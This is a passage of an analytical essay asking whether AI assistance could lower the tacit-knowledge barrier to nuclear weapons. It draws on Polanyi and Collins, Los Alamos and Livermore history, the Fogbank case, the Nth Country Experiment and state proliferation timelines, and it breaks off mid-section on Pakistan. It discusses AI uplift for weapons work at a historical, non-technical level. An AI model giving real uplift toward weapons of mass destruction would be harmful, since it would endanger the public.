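# Could AI assistance erode the tacit knowledge barrier to nuclear weapons?

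## What is tacit knowledge, and what does a nuclear weapon require?

Every nuclear weapon depends on a chain reaction in which atomic nuclei split. The basic physics of that reaction has been in textbooks for decades, but only about ten states have built a weapon, and there is no public evidence that any non-state group (a terrorist or other organisation that is neither a government nor sponsored by one) has done so. The most obvious obstacle is fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium, which every nuclear weapon needs and which takes a large industrial effort to produce. Sociologists and historians of science have pointed to a less visible obstacle, which they call tacit knowledge. They argue that much of the skill of making a weapon exists only in the people who have done the work, so a newcomer with a full set of documents would still have a great deal to learn.

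If they are right, a shortage of skill has helped to hold back proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, to new holders. An AI system that could teach the skill, or do the work of people who have it, might then weaken the barrier. Several leading AI laboratories recently added restrictions to their systems because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons, according to an international safety report cited in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026). That finding does not extend to nuclear weapons. How far it applies to them depends on how much of the difficulty of making one is a matter of knowledge, and on what kind of knowledge that is.

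### Tacit and explicit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain and later turned to philosophy. His motives were partly political. As Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Polanyi feared that governments would take control of science, as he thought Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had done. He believed that scientists should be left alone because no state planner could possess their personal skill.

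The idea has outlasted that quarrel. *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 2009), first published in the 1960s, starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's favourite example was riding a bicycle. A rider who begins to tip over has to steer into a curve on the side of the tilt. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the curve's radius *r* as proportional to *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the angle of imbalance. At twice the speed, the same tilt requires a curve four times as wide. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

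Tacit knowledge includes more than physical skills. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, held that the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. He also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when questioned. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the finding for some years and then confirmed it.

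Polanyi argued that people can teach these skills without being able to put them fully into words. The pupil has to find the knack by his own effort, and once he has found it, he cannot explain it either. Polanyi conceded that a motion study, which breaks a performance into its elementary movements, can identify some of what a skilled person does and help in training. But he thought it could not supply the coordination that joins those movements.

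He then went further and claimed that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since someone has to understand and apply even a plain instruction. That claim is too broad to settle anything about nuclear weapons, because it applies equally to every other subject. But it does show that a document's value depends on its reader, since a manual that leaves a beginner helpless may be all an experienced engineer needs.

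Most of the debate about weapons uses a narrower definition, from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They define explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or ...", and people can therefore store it, copy it and pass it on without ever meeting. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (both quoted in Carrigan, 2007, *Learning to build the bomb*). In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if the designers left no successors, the weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented.

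The bracket in that second definition matters because knowledge that nobody has written down yet could be written down tomorrow, and would then spread like any other text. Only knowledge that cannot be written down is certain to stay out of every archive. The argument that skill is a lasting barrier to proliferation therefore depends on a fair amount of the necessary knowledge being impossible to write down.

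### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, has done the most to distinguish these cases. He began by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s, and found that the process was more like learning a language than collecting information. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

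Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone took the trouble. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins calls it knowledge that is tacit "for no deep reason". The person who has it may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that the other person lacks it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". For example, a cook might give a friend her recipe but leave out the one sentence the friend needs, that her oven runs hot, because she has allowed for it for so long that it no longer occurs to her.

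Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that science can in principle describe such abilities, and Polanyi's formula for balancing is a start, but the description doesn't give anyone the ability.

Riding a bicycle through traffic takes collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a community. The rider has to judge what a driver's hesitation means and how much pushing in the locals will tolerate, which vary by city. Language works the same way, because no single speaker decides what counts as correct. In a magazine article quoted by the blog Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins wrote that individuals can only "borrow" such knowledge. He thinks nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", but adds that this is not a prophecy.

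*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, a paper in the journal *Philosophia Scientiæ*, criticises his collective category, tracing it to an old philosophical habit of confusing logical necessities with facts about groups. It argues that people's ability to understand one another is entirely social, but that explaining it doesn't require a "collective" store of knowledge. The dispute matters less to a would-be weapon builder than to philosophers, since on either view the builder would struggle to pick up a community's judgement without dealing with the community.

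In practice, the three kinds feel alike to the person who lacks them. Whether the missing item is a secret, a knack or a shared standard, the learner gets it by spending time with someone who has it. The three also often occur together. In Collins's example, a machine could take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. So if a laboratory got nowhere until an experienced visitor arrived, that alone does not show whether the visitor brought knowledge that cannot be written down or a few facts that nobody had thought to put in the report. The historical evidence on nuclear weapons is full of such cases, and the two explanations support very different conclusions about AI. A model trained on text could in principle pass on a fact once someone has recorded it. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language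 Models and Scientific Discourse* that such models currently have no access to the spoken exchanges within closed groups of experts, where much scientific knowledge first takes shape.

The tacit knowledge a task requires also changes over time, and a skill that was a serious obstacle in one decade can be built into equipment that people can buy in the next. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. When it was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers have since built most of that skill into a machine, and users now need only learn how to run it.

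### What a weapons programme involves

Broadly, a nuclear weapons programme has four stages: research, including the training of scientists and engineers; acquiring or producing fissile material; weaponisation, which turns that material into a working device; and delivery, which joins the device to something that can carry it to a target. The stages overlap in practice, and each has its own specialists, so there is no single body of "bomb knowledge" for a newcomer to acquire.

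Physics is a small part of what a nuclear weapon requires. Dennis's deliberately incomplete list of what a state would need, besides the will to build one, includes fissile material, processing plants, money, a place to test, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. He says such lists usually leave out tacit knowledge. Carrigan believes that most of the explicit knowledge is already available, and that a successful programme is distinguished by its tacit knowledge, which people gain through their own practice or, best of all, in person from someone who has it.

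This argument has an important limit, because people can create tacit knowledge afresh if they have related skills to build on and room to make mistakes. The people who built the first atomic bombs started with no tacit knowledge of how to build them, because nobody had any. They could acquire it during the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, because they already had plenty of skill from elsewhere. Dennis mentions the experimental physics and chemistry of the early twentieth century, and also amateur radio, which had taught a generation of American physicists to solder and to find faults in electronics.

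For that reason Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper for a programme. He expects more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait. He has in mind states, particularly those with resources, a civilian nuclear industry and the determination to go on. For an organisation with little money and no safe place to work, a long delay could have much the same effect as being stopped.

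What a nuclear weapon requires depends a good deal on who is building it and what they want to build. A state programme normally aims at an arsenal of several weapons that its armed forces can store, rely on and deliver. A non-state group might settle for one crude device, with no concern for reliability or for building a second. The sociologists are most cautious about their own thesis when it comes to crude devices. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article, Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device put together fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts. They offered South Africa, which was a state, as an example of something close to this, and gave the warning as a reason not to be complacent about the spread of fissile material. Even a crude device needs that material, so the material obstacles have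 to be distinguished from the informational ones.

A radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material, typically with ordinary explosives, and causes harm through the blast, contamination and fear. Unlike a nuclear weapon, it involves no chain reaction or nuclear explosion, and its radioactive material need not be fissile. News reports sometimes confuse the two, but evidence that a group wanted a dirty bomb, or that an AI system has discussed one, is of little use in judging a group's prospects of making a nuclear weapon.

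### Language models and uplift

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text. These models can answer questions, explain a subject at whatever level the user asks for, and write software. An agent is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, so it can carry out multi-step tasks on a computer instead of only describing how to do them.

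Researchers who study misuse define "uplift" as the difference between what a person or group can do with AI and what they could do with other available sources. Suppose that beginners with a search engine answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly, and similar beginners with a language model answer 60. The uplift is 20 questions, since the beginners could have answered the other 40 anyway. This is only uplift in answering questions, and a person who can answer more questions about bread does not necessarily bake a better loaf. In any subject that relies heavily on tacit knowledge, there may be a wide gap between answering questions well and doing the work well.

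Discussions of uplift usually focus on novices, and the laboratories had novices in mind when they restricted their models over chemical and biological weapons. The model acts as a tutor, and its uplift depends on how far it can bring a novice towards competence. Separately, AI may extend what experts can do by helping them work faster, cover a neighbouring speciality, or get by with a smaller staff. This second kind of misuse has already happened with conventional arms. Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, quotes a report by the AI developer Anthropic on a group in northern Yemen that used the company's model Claude in place of human software engineers in missile programmes.

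Those programmes were not nuclear, but the phrase "in place of" matters. A tutor weakens a skill barrier by teaching the skill, whereas an agent that does the work removes the need for anyone in the group to learn it. An agent can do this only for work that a computer can complete from start to finish. Somebody in the group still needs the skill for work done by hand with real materials.

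## Does weapon design depend on knowledge that cannot be written down?

Design seems likely to depend less on tacit knowledge than any other part of a weapons programme, because designers produce drawings, equations and computer files that anyone who obtains them can copy. If unwritten skill matters even in design, published physics is a poor guide to how close a newcomer is to a weapon.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in a 1995 article that tacit knowledge does matter in nuclear weapon design. MacKenzie reprinted the article with few changes in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They drew on the history of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and compared the histories of the states that built a bomb afterwards. They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, most of them at Los Alamos or its later rival,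 Livermore in California. They had no security clearance and sought none, so the interviews covered how designers work and left out the features of particular weapons. They considered the evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive.

### What Los Alamos had not expected

The physicists of the Manhattan Project thought at first that the hard part would be producing the fissile material, and that turning it into a bomb would be simple by comparison. Edward Teller, later the chief promoter of the hydrogen bomb, remembered a colleague advising him not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. In their newspaper article, Mackenzie and Spinardi identify the colleague as Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate. The laboratory's founders imagined something like a large university physics department, but within three years it had several thousand staff.

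Much of that growth was in engineering, which the physicists had underestimated. They had to design and test equipment that they had expected the armed forces to supply. They hired an entomologist and other biologists, who knew how to handle very small samples. At one point the theoretical work was "too formal and mathematical", and the physicists got their feel for the problem largely from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, an experienced British expert on fluid flow. They also relied on lengthy calculations. For weeks a group of women, many of them married to the scientists, worked through the arithmetic on mechanical calculators, each performing a single operation and passing on the result.

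This history shows that nuclear physics was far from enough to design a weapon. It is weaker evidence that the other knowledge required could not be written down, because a first attempt at anything turns up a great deal of ordinary information that nobody has yet recorded. Los Alamos recorded much of what it learned. Later weapon design is a better test of the sociologists' thesis, because designers by then had extensive records and computers.

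### What designers mean by judgment

The weapon designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were emphatic that personal skill still mattered a great deal, despite advances in computing. Large computer programs, which designers call codes, had replaced the rooms of human calculators. A modern American code ran to between 100,000 and a million lines, and the laboratories had always had the world's fastest computers. By the late 1980s some people in the laboratories thought that weapon design had become routine, even "dull".

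They began by explaining how a code differs from a real explosion. Most of the physics in the codes is uncontroversial, but working out what it implies for a particular object is harder, and every code contains approximations. One designer said that nobody could even write down all the relevant equations, much less solve them. Another said that the codes explain at best 95 per cent of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only 50. The laboratories therefore adjusted each code against the results of past nuclear tests, and did not use a new one until it could reproduce them. Even then, designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it, and sometimes nobody knew why a code had given the right answer.

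Testing narrowed this gap but did not close it. An explosion destroys nearby instruments almost at once, and the surviving data mostly show only the sum of everything that happened in a very short time. Several models may fit the same total, and a model that fits one test may be badly wrong in other circumstances. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests were experiments to improve understanding of the physics, not to try out new weapons, and they had the same limitation. Tests were also expensive and politically sensitive, so there were never enough to try a warhead under every condition it might meet.

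Designers filled the gap with what they called "judgment", a feel for which parts of a code to trust and for whether a weapon would still work after years in storage or a small variation in manufacture. They said they developed it over years of moving between theory, codes, production problems and test results. Several described their work as an art. One had tried to put all of this judgment into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

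The interviewees estimated that a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become a useful designer and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty. Another counted about forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. These are small numbers for a country that then had many thousands of warheads, and both sociologists expected them to keep falling as people retired.

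New designers learned by working alongside older ones. They took their computer results and their readings of test data to senior colleagues for criticism, and no design went into production without intensive review. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied the Livermore laboratory first-hand, found the process harsh. One designer told him that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over how their ideas were received. Gusterson's book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) interprets the nuclear test as a rite of passage, in which a young designer commits himself to a prediction and his colleagues see whether it comes true.

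If Gusterson is right, this apprenticeship both teaches designers and shows their colleagues whose judgment they can rely on. A very good textbook might do some of the teaching, but a group of beginners could not learn from it which of them to believe when they disagreed. A newcomer without such a community could have a sound design and not know that it was sound.

The people who build the weapons have unwritten skills too. A drawing shows a perfect sphere, but no machinist can make one. For one check on a warhead, engineers tried several instruments and found none as good as the human eye. When parts arrived with small nicks or scratches, the production plants asked the designers whether the damage mattered, and in the late 1980s Livermore was answering 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon. The collected testimony on these problems contains many remarks like the one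 that documentation "has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and workers in the plants learned to make up for what it left out.

### Could the designers have written more of it down?

It's not obvious how much of this knowledge is tacit in the strong sense. People who have a skill are poor judges of whether anyone could put it into words. Polanyi could state the rule for staying upright on a bicycle, though hardly any cyclist can. The designer who abandoned his textbook complained that the subject kept changing, but a changing subject can still be written down if the textbook is revised often. Secrecy must also have kept a good deal off paper. On the other hand, the shared sense of whose word counts, and of how large a departure from the drawing is acceptable, looks very much like what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that the knowledge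 behind judgment had not been codified and perhaps could not be, and their interviews do not show whether it could.

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has proposed a "transactional" view of tacit knowledge. On a view of that kind, whether a piece of knowledge is tacit depends on who is passing it to whom. This fits poorly with the idea that tacit knowledge is a stock that a laboratory holds and loses as people retire. Retirements still matter, but how much depends on who is left to read what the retired people wrote.

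Many of the designers also had a motive to claim that only experienced people with access to tests can keep the weapons reliable. When they were interviewed, a ban on nuclear testing was in prospect, and they opposed one. The two sociologists acknowledged that some of the testimony might be the self-justification of an elite whose occupation was under threat. At a 1993 meeting of 22 leading current and former members of Los Alamos, one suggested that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its capability to design and certify weapons altogether. This may have been a sincere view or a bargaining position.

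Better evidence comes from the voluntary pause in testing that the United States observed between 1958 and 1961, before any of these interviews. People who were there recalled that designers came to trust their computer codes more as the pause went on, particularly the younger ones, once some of the senior staff had left. When testing resumed, an explosion intended to check the effects of ageing showed that the designers had severely underestimated them, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile. This account still comes from the laboratories, but it includes a test result as well as opinion.

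### Uninvention, in a qualified sense

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from these premises that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, and this conclusion made their article famous. Most people who write about disarmament assume the opposite, because the knowledge will always exist. Explicit knowledge will, since it is now in too many libraries to disappear, but skills decay when nobody practises them. If all design and production stopped for about two generations, until nobody with the skills was left, a later government might have every diagram and instruction from the old laboratories, but its engineers would still have to rediscover what the documents left out. Explicit knowledge is much easier to copy than to create, but there would be no tacit knowledge left to copy, so there is no reason in principle to expect the second creation to be easier than the first.

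The sociologists qualified this heavily. Unlike the physicists of 1942, the new engineers would know that a bomb is possible, and that knowledge alone saves effort. They could bring skills from other fields, especially the nuclear power industry, and they might not need to follow the elaborate path that earlier programmes took. The sociologists ended by comparing tacit knowledge to friction, because having to acquire it slows a programme down and gives other countries more time to notice it through inspections and intelligence.

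Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, has since made the idea part of a wider account. He treats a weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings, and disarmament as the "unmaking" of all of it, with the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part. This claim is more cautious and therefore easier to accept. Lost skill would do most to keep a state disarmed if the state had also lost the factories and organisations where people could relearn it.

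No country has yet tested whether a two-generation gap in weapon design would lead to uninvention. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, but its community of designers changed its training methods and carried on. The laboratories received some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, continued underground experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, and recruited a new generation of scientists. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that senior managers have nevertheless said in many interviews that the reliability of the stockpile ultimately rests on expert judgment.

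The premise also has to be tested differently for proliferation than for uninvention, which is about experts losing a skill. Would-be proliferators never had the skill, and they do not need to match an American designer of the 1980s.

### Livermore's first tests

The early Livermore laboratory comes close to a natural experiment on whether weapon designers need knowledge that documents don't contain. It opened in September 1952 as the second American weapons laboratory, and very few of its staff had designed a weapon before. Its core was a group of about forty people from the University of California at Berkeley, about twenty of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Anyone there with the right clearance could consult the diagrams and data that Los Alamos had produced. But they often lacked easy contact with the people who had produced them, because Los Alamos staff resented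 Teller, the new laboratory's founder, for his criticism and for the credit they felt he had denied them.

The Livermore laboratory's first test, in Nevada on 31 March 1953, failed, leaving more than half of the device's 90-metre steel tower standing. A second test eleven days later also failed. Livermore's first attempt at a hydrogen bomb, in April 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory did not have a successful test until March 1955, and people began to trust it as a design organisation only a year after that.

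Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos. It wanted to be a laboratory of new ideas, and its first two devices explored an approach that it hoped would lead to smaller weapons. Their failure is weak evidence about whether documents alone are enough to repeat an old design, and MacKenzie and Spinardi gave the decision not to copy as part of the explanation. The episode does suggest that a full set of records did not tell these talented physicists how far they could safely depart from existing designs, which experienced colleagues might have been able to tell them.

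The sociologists also reported that other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, including those by designers who had little or no contact with anyone who had built a bomb before. They accepted this as evidence against any strong version of their view, and then considered how much time and labour those programmes had needed.

### Fogbank

The best-documented American case of lost know-how concerns the manufacture of Fogbank, a material used in some US warheads. Fogbank is a code name, and the material's composition and purpose are secret. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US stockpile, began work on refurbishing the W76, a warhead that the Navy carries on submarine missiles. The agency needed new Fogbank for the W76 and had trouble making it.

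The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost everyone with experience of the work had since retired or left. The old production facilities had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained. NNSA knew this and listed Fogbank among the highest risks of the programme. It planned to open a new plant early, giving staff two years to relearn the process, and to let them practise in the pilot plant until the new one opened. It also considered a substitute that would be cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. NNSA had itself warned, in a review of an earlier warhead programme, that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a mistake.

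The new plant opened about a year late. Work in the pilot plant stopped for a time when the agency moved the money to other programmes. In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches and launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", but the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was still a year late. The problems cost $69 million in total: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to revive the substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant and its idle technicians on standby.

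NNSA rejected part of this account. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material. It conceded that the departure of experienced staff had "complicated" starting again from nothing, but said that it had resolved every problem and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The disagreement is therefore more about the word "lost" than about what happened.

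They differ more seriously over the cause. A commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and incompetent management had at least as much to do with the trouble as any shortage of trained people. The audit gives that view a good deal of support. GAO noted that the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the whole programme, and its main criticism was that NNSA did not follow its own sensible plan for relearning the process. In a later status note, GAO said that NNSA had not acted on GAO's recommendation to set a realistic schedule for the W76, and that the problem persisted.

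Fogbank is weak evidence that some knowledge cannot be written down, because the simplest explanation is that people could have kept better records in the 1980s and did not. However, the case is strong evidence that an archive can have gaps its owners discover only when they try to use it, even at one of the two organisations in the world with the most experience of such work.

The Navy also strongly preferred Fogbank because the material had a proven record in nuclear tests, and nobody could show conclusively with the computer models of 2000 that a substitute would behave the same way. Losing the know-how was expensive because the Navy wanted the same material again. An organisation that maintains an ageing arsenal without nuclear tests has a greater need to reproduce the original material than somebody building a first weapon does.

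### The Nth Country Experiment

The most direct evidence on the other side comes from Livermore itself. In the early 1960s American officials worried about the "Nth country", the next state to build a bomb. In spring 1964 the laboratory began testing whether a few capable physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons and no secret information could produce a credible design. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has released the available records of the project, but government reviewers removed most of the substance, including the main conclusions.

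David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began the work. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for an ordinary post at the laboratory. They could use any published source and get unclassified help with computing. They had to design a weapon that a small country could build in small numbers and that would significantly affect its foreign relations. The laboratory had planned for one year, but Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and presented it for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967.

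The designers learned whether their device would have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore. Dobson remembered James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, telling them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. A State Department notice from the time called the design workable. The designers believed it was credible without a real test, but they could see no way to say the same of a hydrogen bomb.

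This is a serious problem for the view that design itself is the barrier. These men had no apprenticeship, no senior designer to review their drafts and no test data to adjust a code against. In three years of part-time work, they did what the sociologists' interviewees said took five to ten years merely to learn. They were also limited to what libraries held in the 1960s. In the 1970s a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, became famous for a bomb design he wrote as a term paper from public sources. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere.

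But the experiment tested less than its reputation suggests. Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory was very selective and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory. The managers understood that experts can pass on information without intending to, so they insisted that the committee overseeing the project communicate with the three only in writing, in case a raised eyebrow or a look of surprise gave something away. It is hard to say whether this precaution worked completely, because reviewers have deleted the contents of the final report's section on possible security leaks, at the laboratory and in the open literature.

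The three physicists were also allowed to assume that their imaginary country had the laboratories, factories and workshops of a weapons programme. An appendix estimated that facilities for producing the fissile material would cost $60 million in the money of the time, plus $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. But no one had to run these plants or find out on the shop floor which instructions were incomplete. According to the National Security Archive, the final report apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from, but nobody gave it to one. Accounts from the production plants indicate that even professional drawings turned out to be incomplete at that stage.

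Finally, Dobson and Selden had confidence in their calculations, but the judgment that the design would work came from people at Livermore who had seen many real weapons succeed and fail. A country working alone would have had to trust its own physicists or carry out a test. The experiment showed that able people could reach a plausible first design from open literature, but not that they could have known it was good or built the weapon.

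Frank took the same view when he introduced the briefings. He allowed that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. Many Americans after the war, by contrast, had believed that the atomic bomb had a secret that a spy could carry away on a few sheets of paper. Frank held his view even though he had just watched three outsiders succeed at design.

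### Arsenals and single devices

The disagreement narrows considerably once the type of weapon is specified. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had spent their careers on advanced warheads, under pressure to get the most energy from the least weight. Some described these designs as near a cliff, where a small change in conditions could greatly change the result, and all agreed that experienced judgment was essential for them. One source told the sociologists that much of the physics of more basic, bulkier weapons is "quite forgiving", and the need for judgment there is more open to dispute. The interviews, the ageing problem, the scratched parts and Fogbank all concern advanced arsenals, so they provide a lot of evidence about whether the United States can keep its weapons reliable but little about the minimum that a first device requires.

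The size of past programmes may likewise exaggerate how difficult weapon design is. In the cases where the numbers are known, states employed between several hundred and a thousand or more people on design alone. But nearly all of these states wanted an arsenal, and treated the first bomb as a step towards better ones. They also had a strong reason for caution. The plutonium for the first American bombs had cost something like a billion dollars at 1940s prices, so hiring more engineers and repeating experiments many times was cheap by comparison. Some of those people were therefore there to reduce the risk of an expensive failure, and we cannot tell from the figures how few would have been enough if their government had been willing to accept a higher risk.

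Experts have argued since the 1970s about how little expertise a crude bomb requires. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos weapon designer, warned then that anyone who obtained fissile material could make a crude but workable bomb with readily available equipment and knowledge, and the journalist John McPhee brought his warning to a wide public. Teller dismissed the idea of a bomb built secretly in somebody's garage as a myth. Taylor later co-wrote a more guarded analysis, which still concluded that a terrorist group with the material could build a weapon, but only with the direct participation of experts in several quite different fields. It also held that published descriptions of the work were no substitute for experience, and that even experienced people could run into substantial problems.

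Selden, who had helped produce a weapon design from library books in the Nth Country Experiment, came to a similar view. Decades later, he thought it certainly possible for a terrorist group to build a weapon, but only if its members had real technical ability and large resources. MacKenzie and Spinardi preferred Taylor's later account to his earlier one and hoped it was right. But they knew of nobody who had tried the quick route, so they had no direct evidence of how it would go and kept to their warning about crude devices.

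## What slowed states that already had documents or outside help?

No public record exists of anyone trying the quick route to a crude device, so almost all the evidence about newcomers comes from states. Several of them started with information from spies, suppliers or allies that Manhattan Project scientists had to work out themselves. If lack of information had been the main obstacle, these states should have been quick.

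The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), timed 17 state projects from the decision to seek a bomb until the first successful test or the state gave up. For the few states that fielded weapons without testing them, he used the date of fielding. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, taking about 17 years on average. Over the same decades the physics became much easier to look up, and most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before they began, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had not.

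Five of these projects make a useful comparison because each had help of a different kind. The times below are Hymans's.

| State | Information received | People and industry | Time | What held it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Stolen American documents | Strong physicists, no nuclear industry | Success in 4 years | Building the industry and relearning American practice |
| Britain | Its own veterans of Los Alamos | Experienced scientists, an industrial economy | Success in 6 years | The end of American cooperation |
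| Pakistan | Enrichment plans taken from Europe, reportedly a Chinese weapon design | Scientists trained abroad, weak industry | Success in 18 years | Poor plans, reliance on suppliers, internal rivalry |
| Libya | Enrichment equipment, training and weapon drawings | Very few scientists, little industry | Gave up after 33 years | Lack of staff, sanctions, wavering commitment |
| Iraq | Published research, later some foreign equipment | More scientists than Libya, weak industry | Stopped after 9 years | Infighting, hidden failures, war |

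Hymans warns that every list of this kind is unreliable. The order of the five states is more trustworthy than the durations, which depend on how the years are counted. Pakistan's 18 years run from 1972 to 1990, but counting to its first weapon test in 1998 would give 26. Libya's 33 years include long periods in which very little happened.

### Britain and the Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos as a member of the British team and passed what he learned to Soviet intelligence. After the war he worked on Britain's own bomb. Dennis points out that both countries started from the same source, but Britain had Fuchs himself while the Soviets had his documents. If tacit knowledge travels with people, Britain should have had the advantage.

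Britain took six years, two more than the Soviet Union. It had Fuchs and other Los Alamos veterans, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut them off from their American colleagues. British designers also worried about the safety of one American wartime practice, and ended up with a slightly different device. France had no one like Fuchs and also took six years.

The Soviet programme had excellent plans but still had to create an entire nuclear industry, which took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. According to Dennis, Soviet engineers had to reinvent working practices that the Americans had already developed, because the documents did not contain them. Carrigan notes that the stolen documents were useful in early Soviet experiments, so espionage presumably saved some time, though nobody can say how much. The plants would have taken years to build in any case, and the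 Soviets learned as they built them.

This pair does not show that documents are worth more than people. Fuchs was one theorist among thousands of staff, and he could not have brought the skills of the machinists and plant operators back to Britain. Stalin also gave his programme a priority that no British government could match. Dennis argues that in both countries tacit knowledge "didn't so much move as it was invented anew".

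Hiring one person can transfer a skill if that person has all of it. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, and his group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but physicists elsewhere often could not build one until they hired one of his students. A weapons programme needs too many specialities for any one recruit to have them all.

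Carrigan found that states that succeeded or made significant progress almost never recruited foreigners for any important part of the work. They used their own citizens and sent some of the first generation abroad to train. Her model case is South Africa, which had capable scientists of its own by the 1950s and sent some of them to European and American laboratories under programs to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. By Hymans's count, South Africa's project then took five years, the shortest time of any begun since 1970.

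After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States paid for programmes to keep former Soviet weapons scientists at home, fearing that they would sell their skills to other governments. Carrigan reports that there was no mass exodus, although Libya, North Korea and Pakistan all had weapons programmes at the time. The American programmes may have helped prevent one, though she describes their progress as slow. In her account, the main reason was that states looking for expertise mostly sent students abroad rather than bringing in foreign experts. But Iraq also sent people abroad and never built a weapon, so foreign training is not enough on its own.

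### Pakistan and the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Europe in the 1970s and took home plans for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The plans belonged to Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium. Pakistan's industry could not produce much of what the plans required, so Khan assembled a network of foreign suppliers. The network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The technology is usually described as a short cut for Pakistan and the later buyers.

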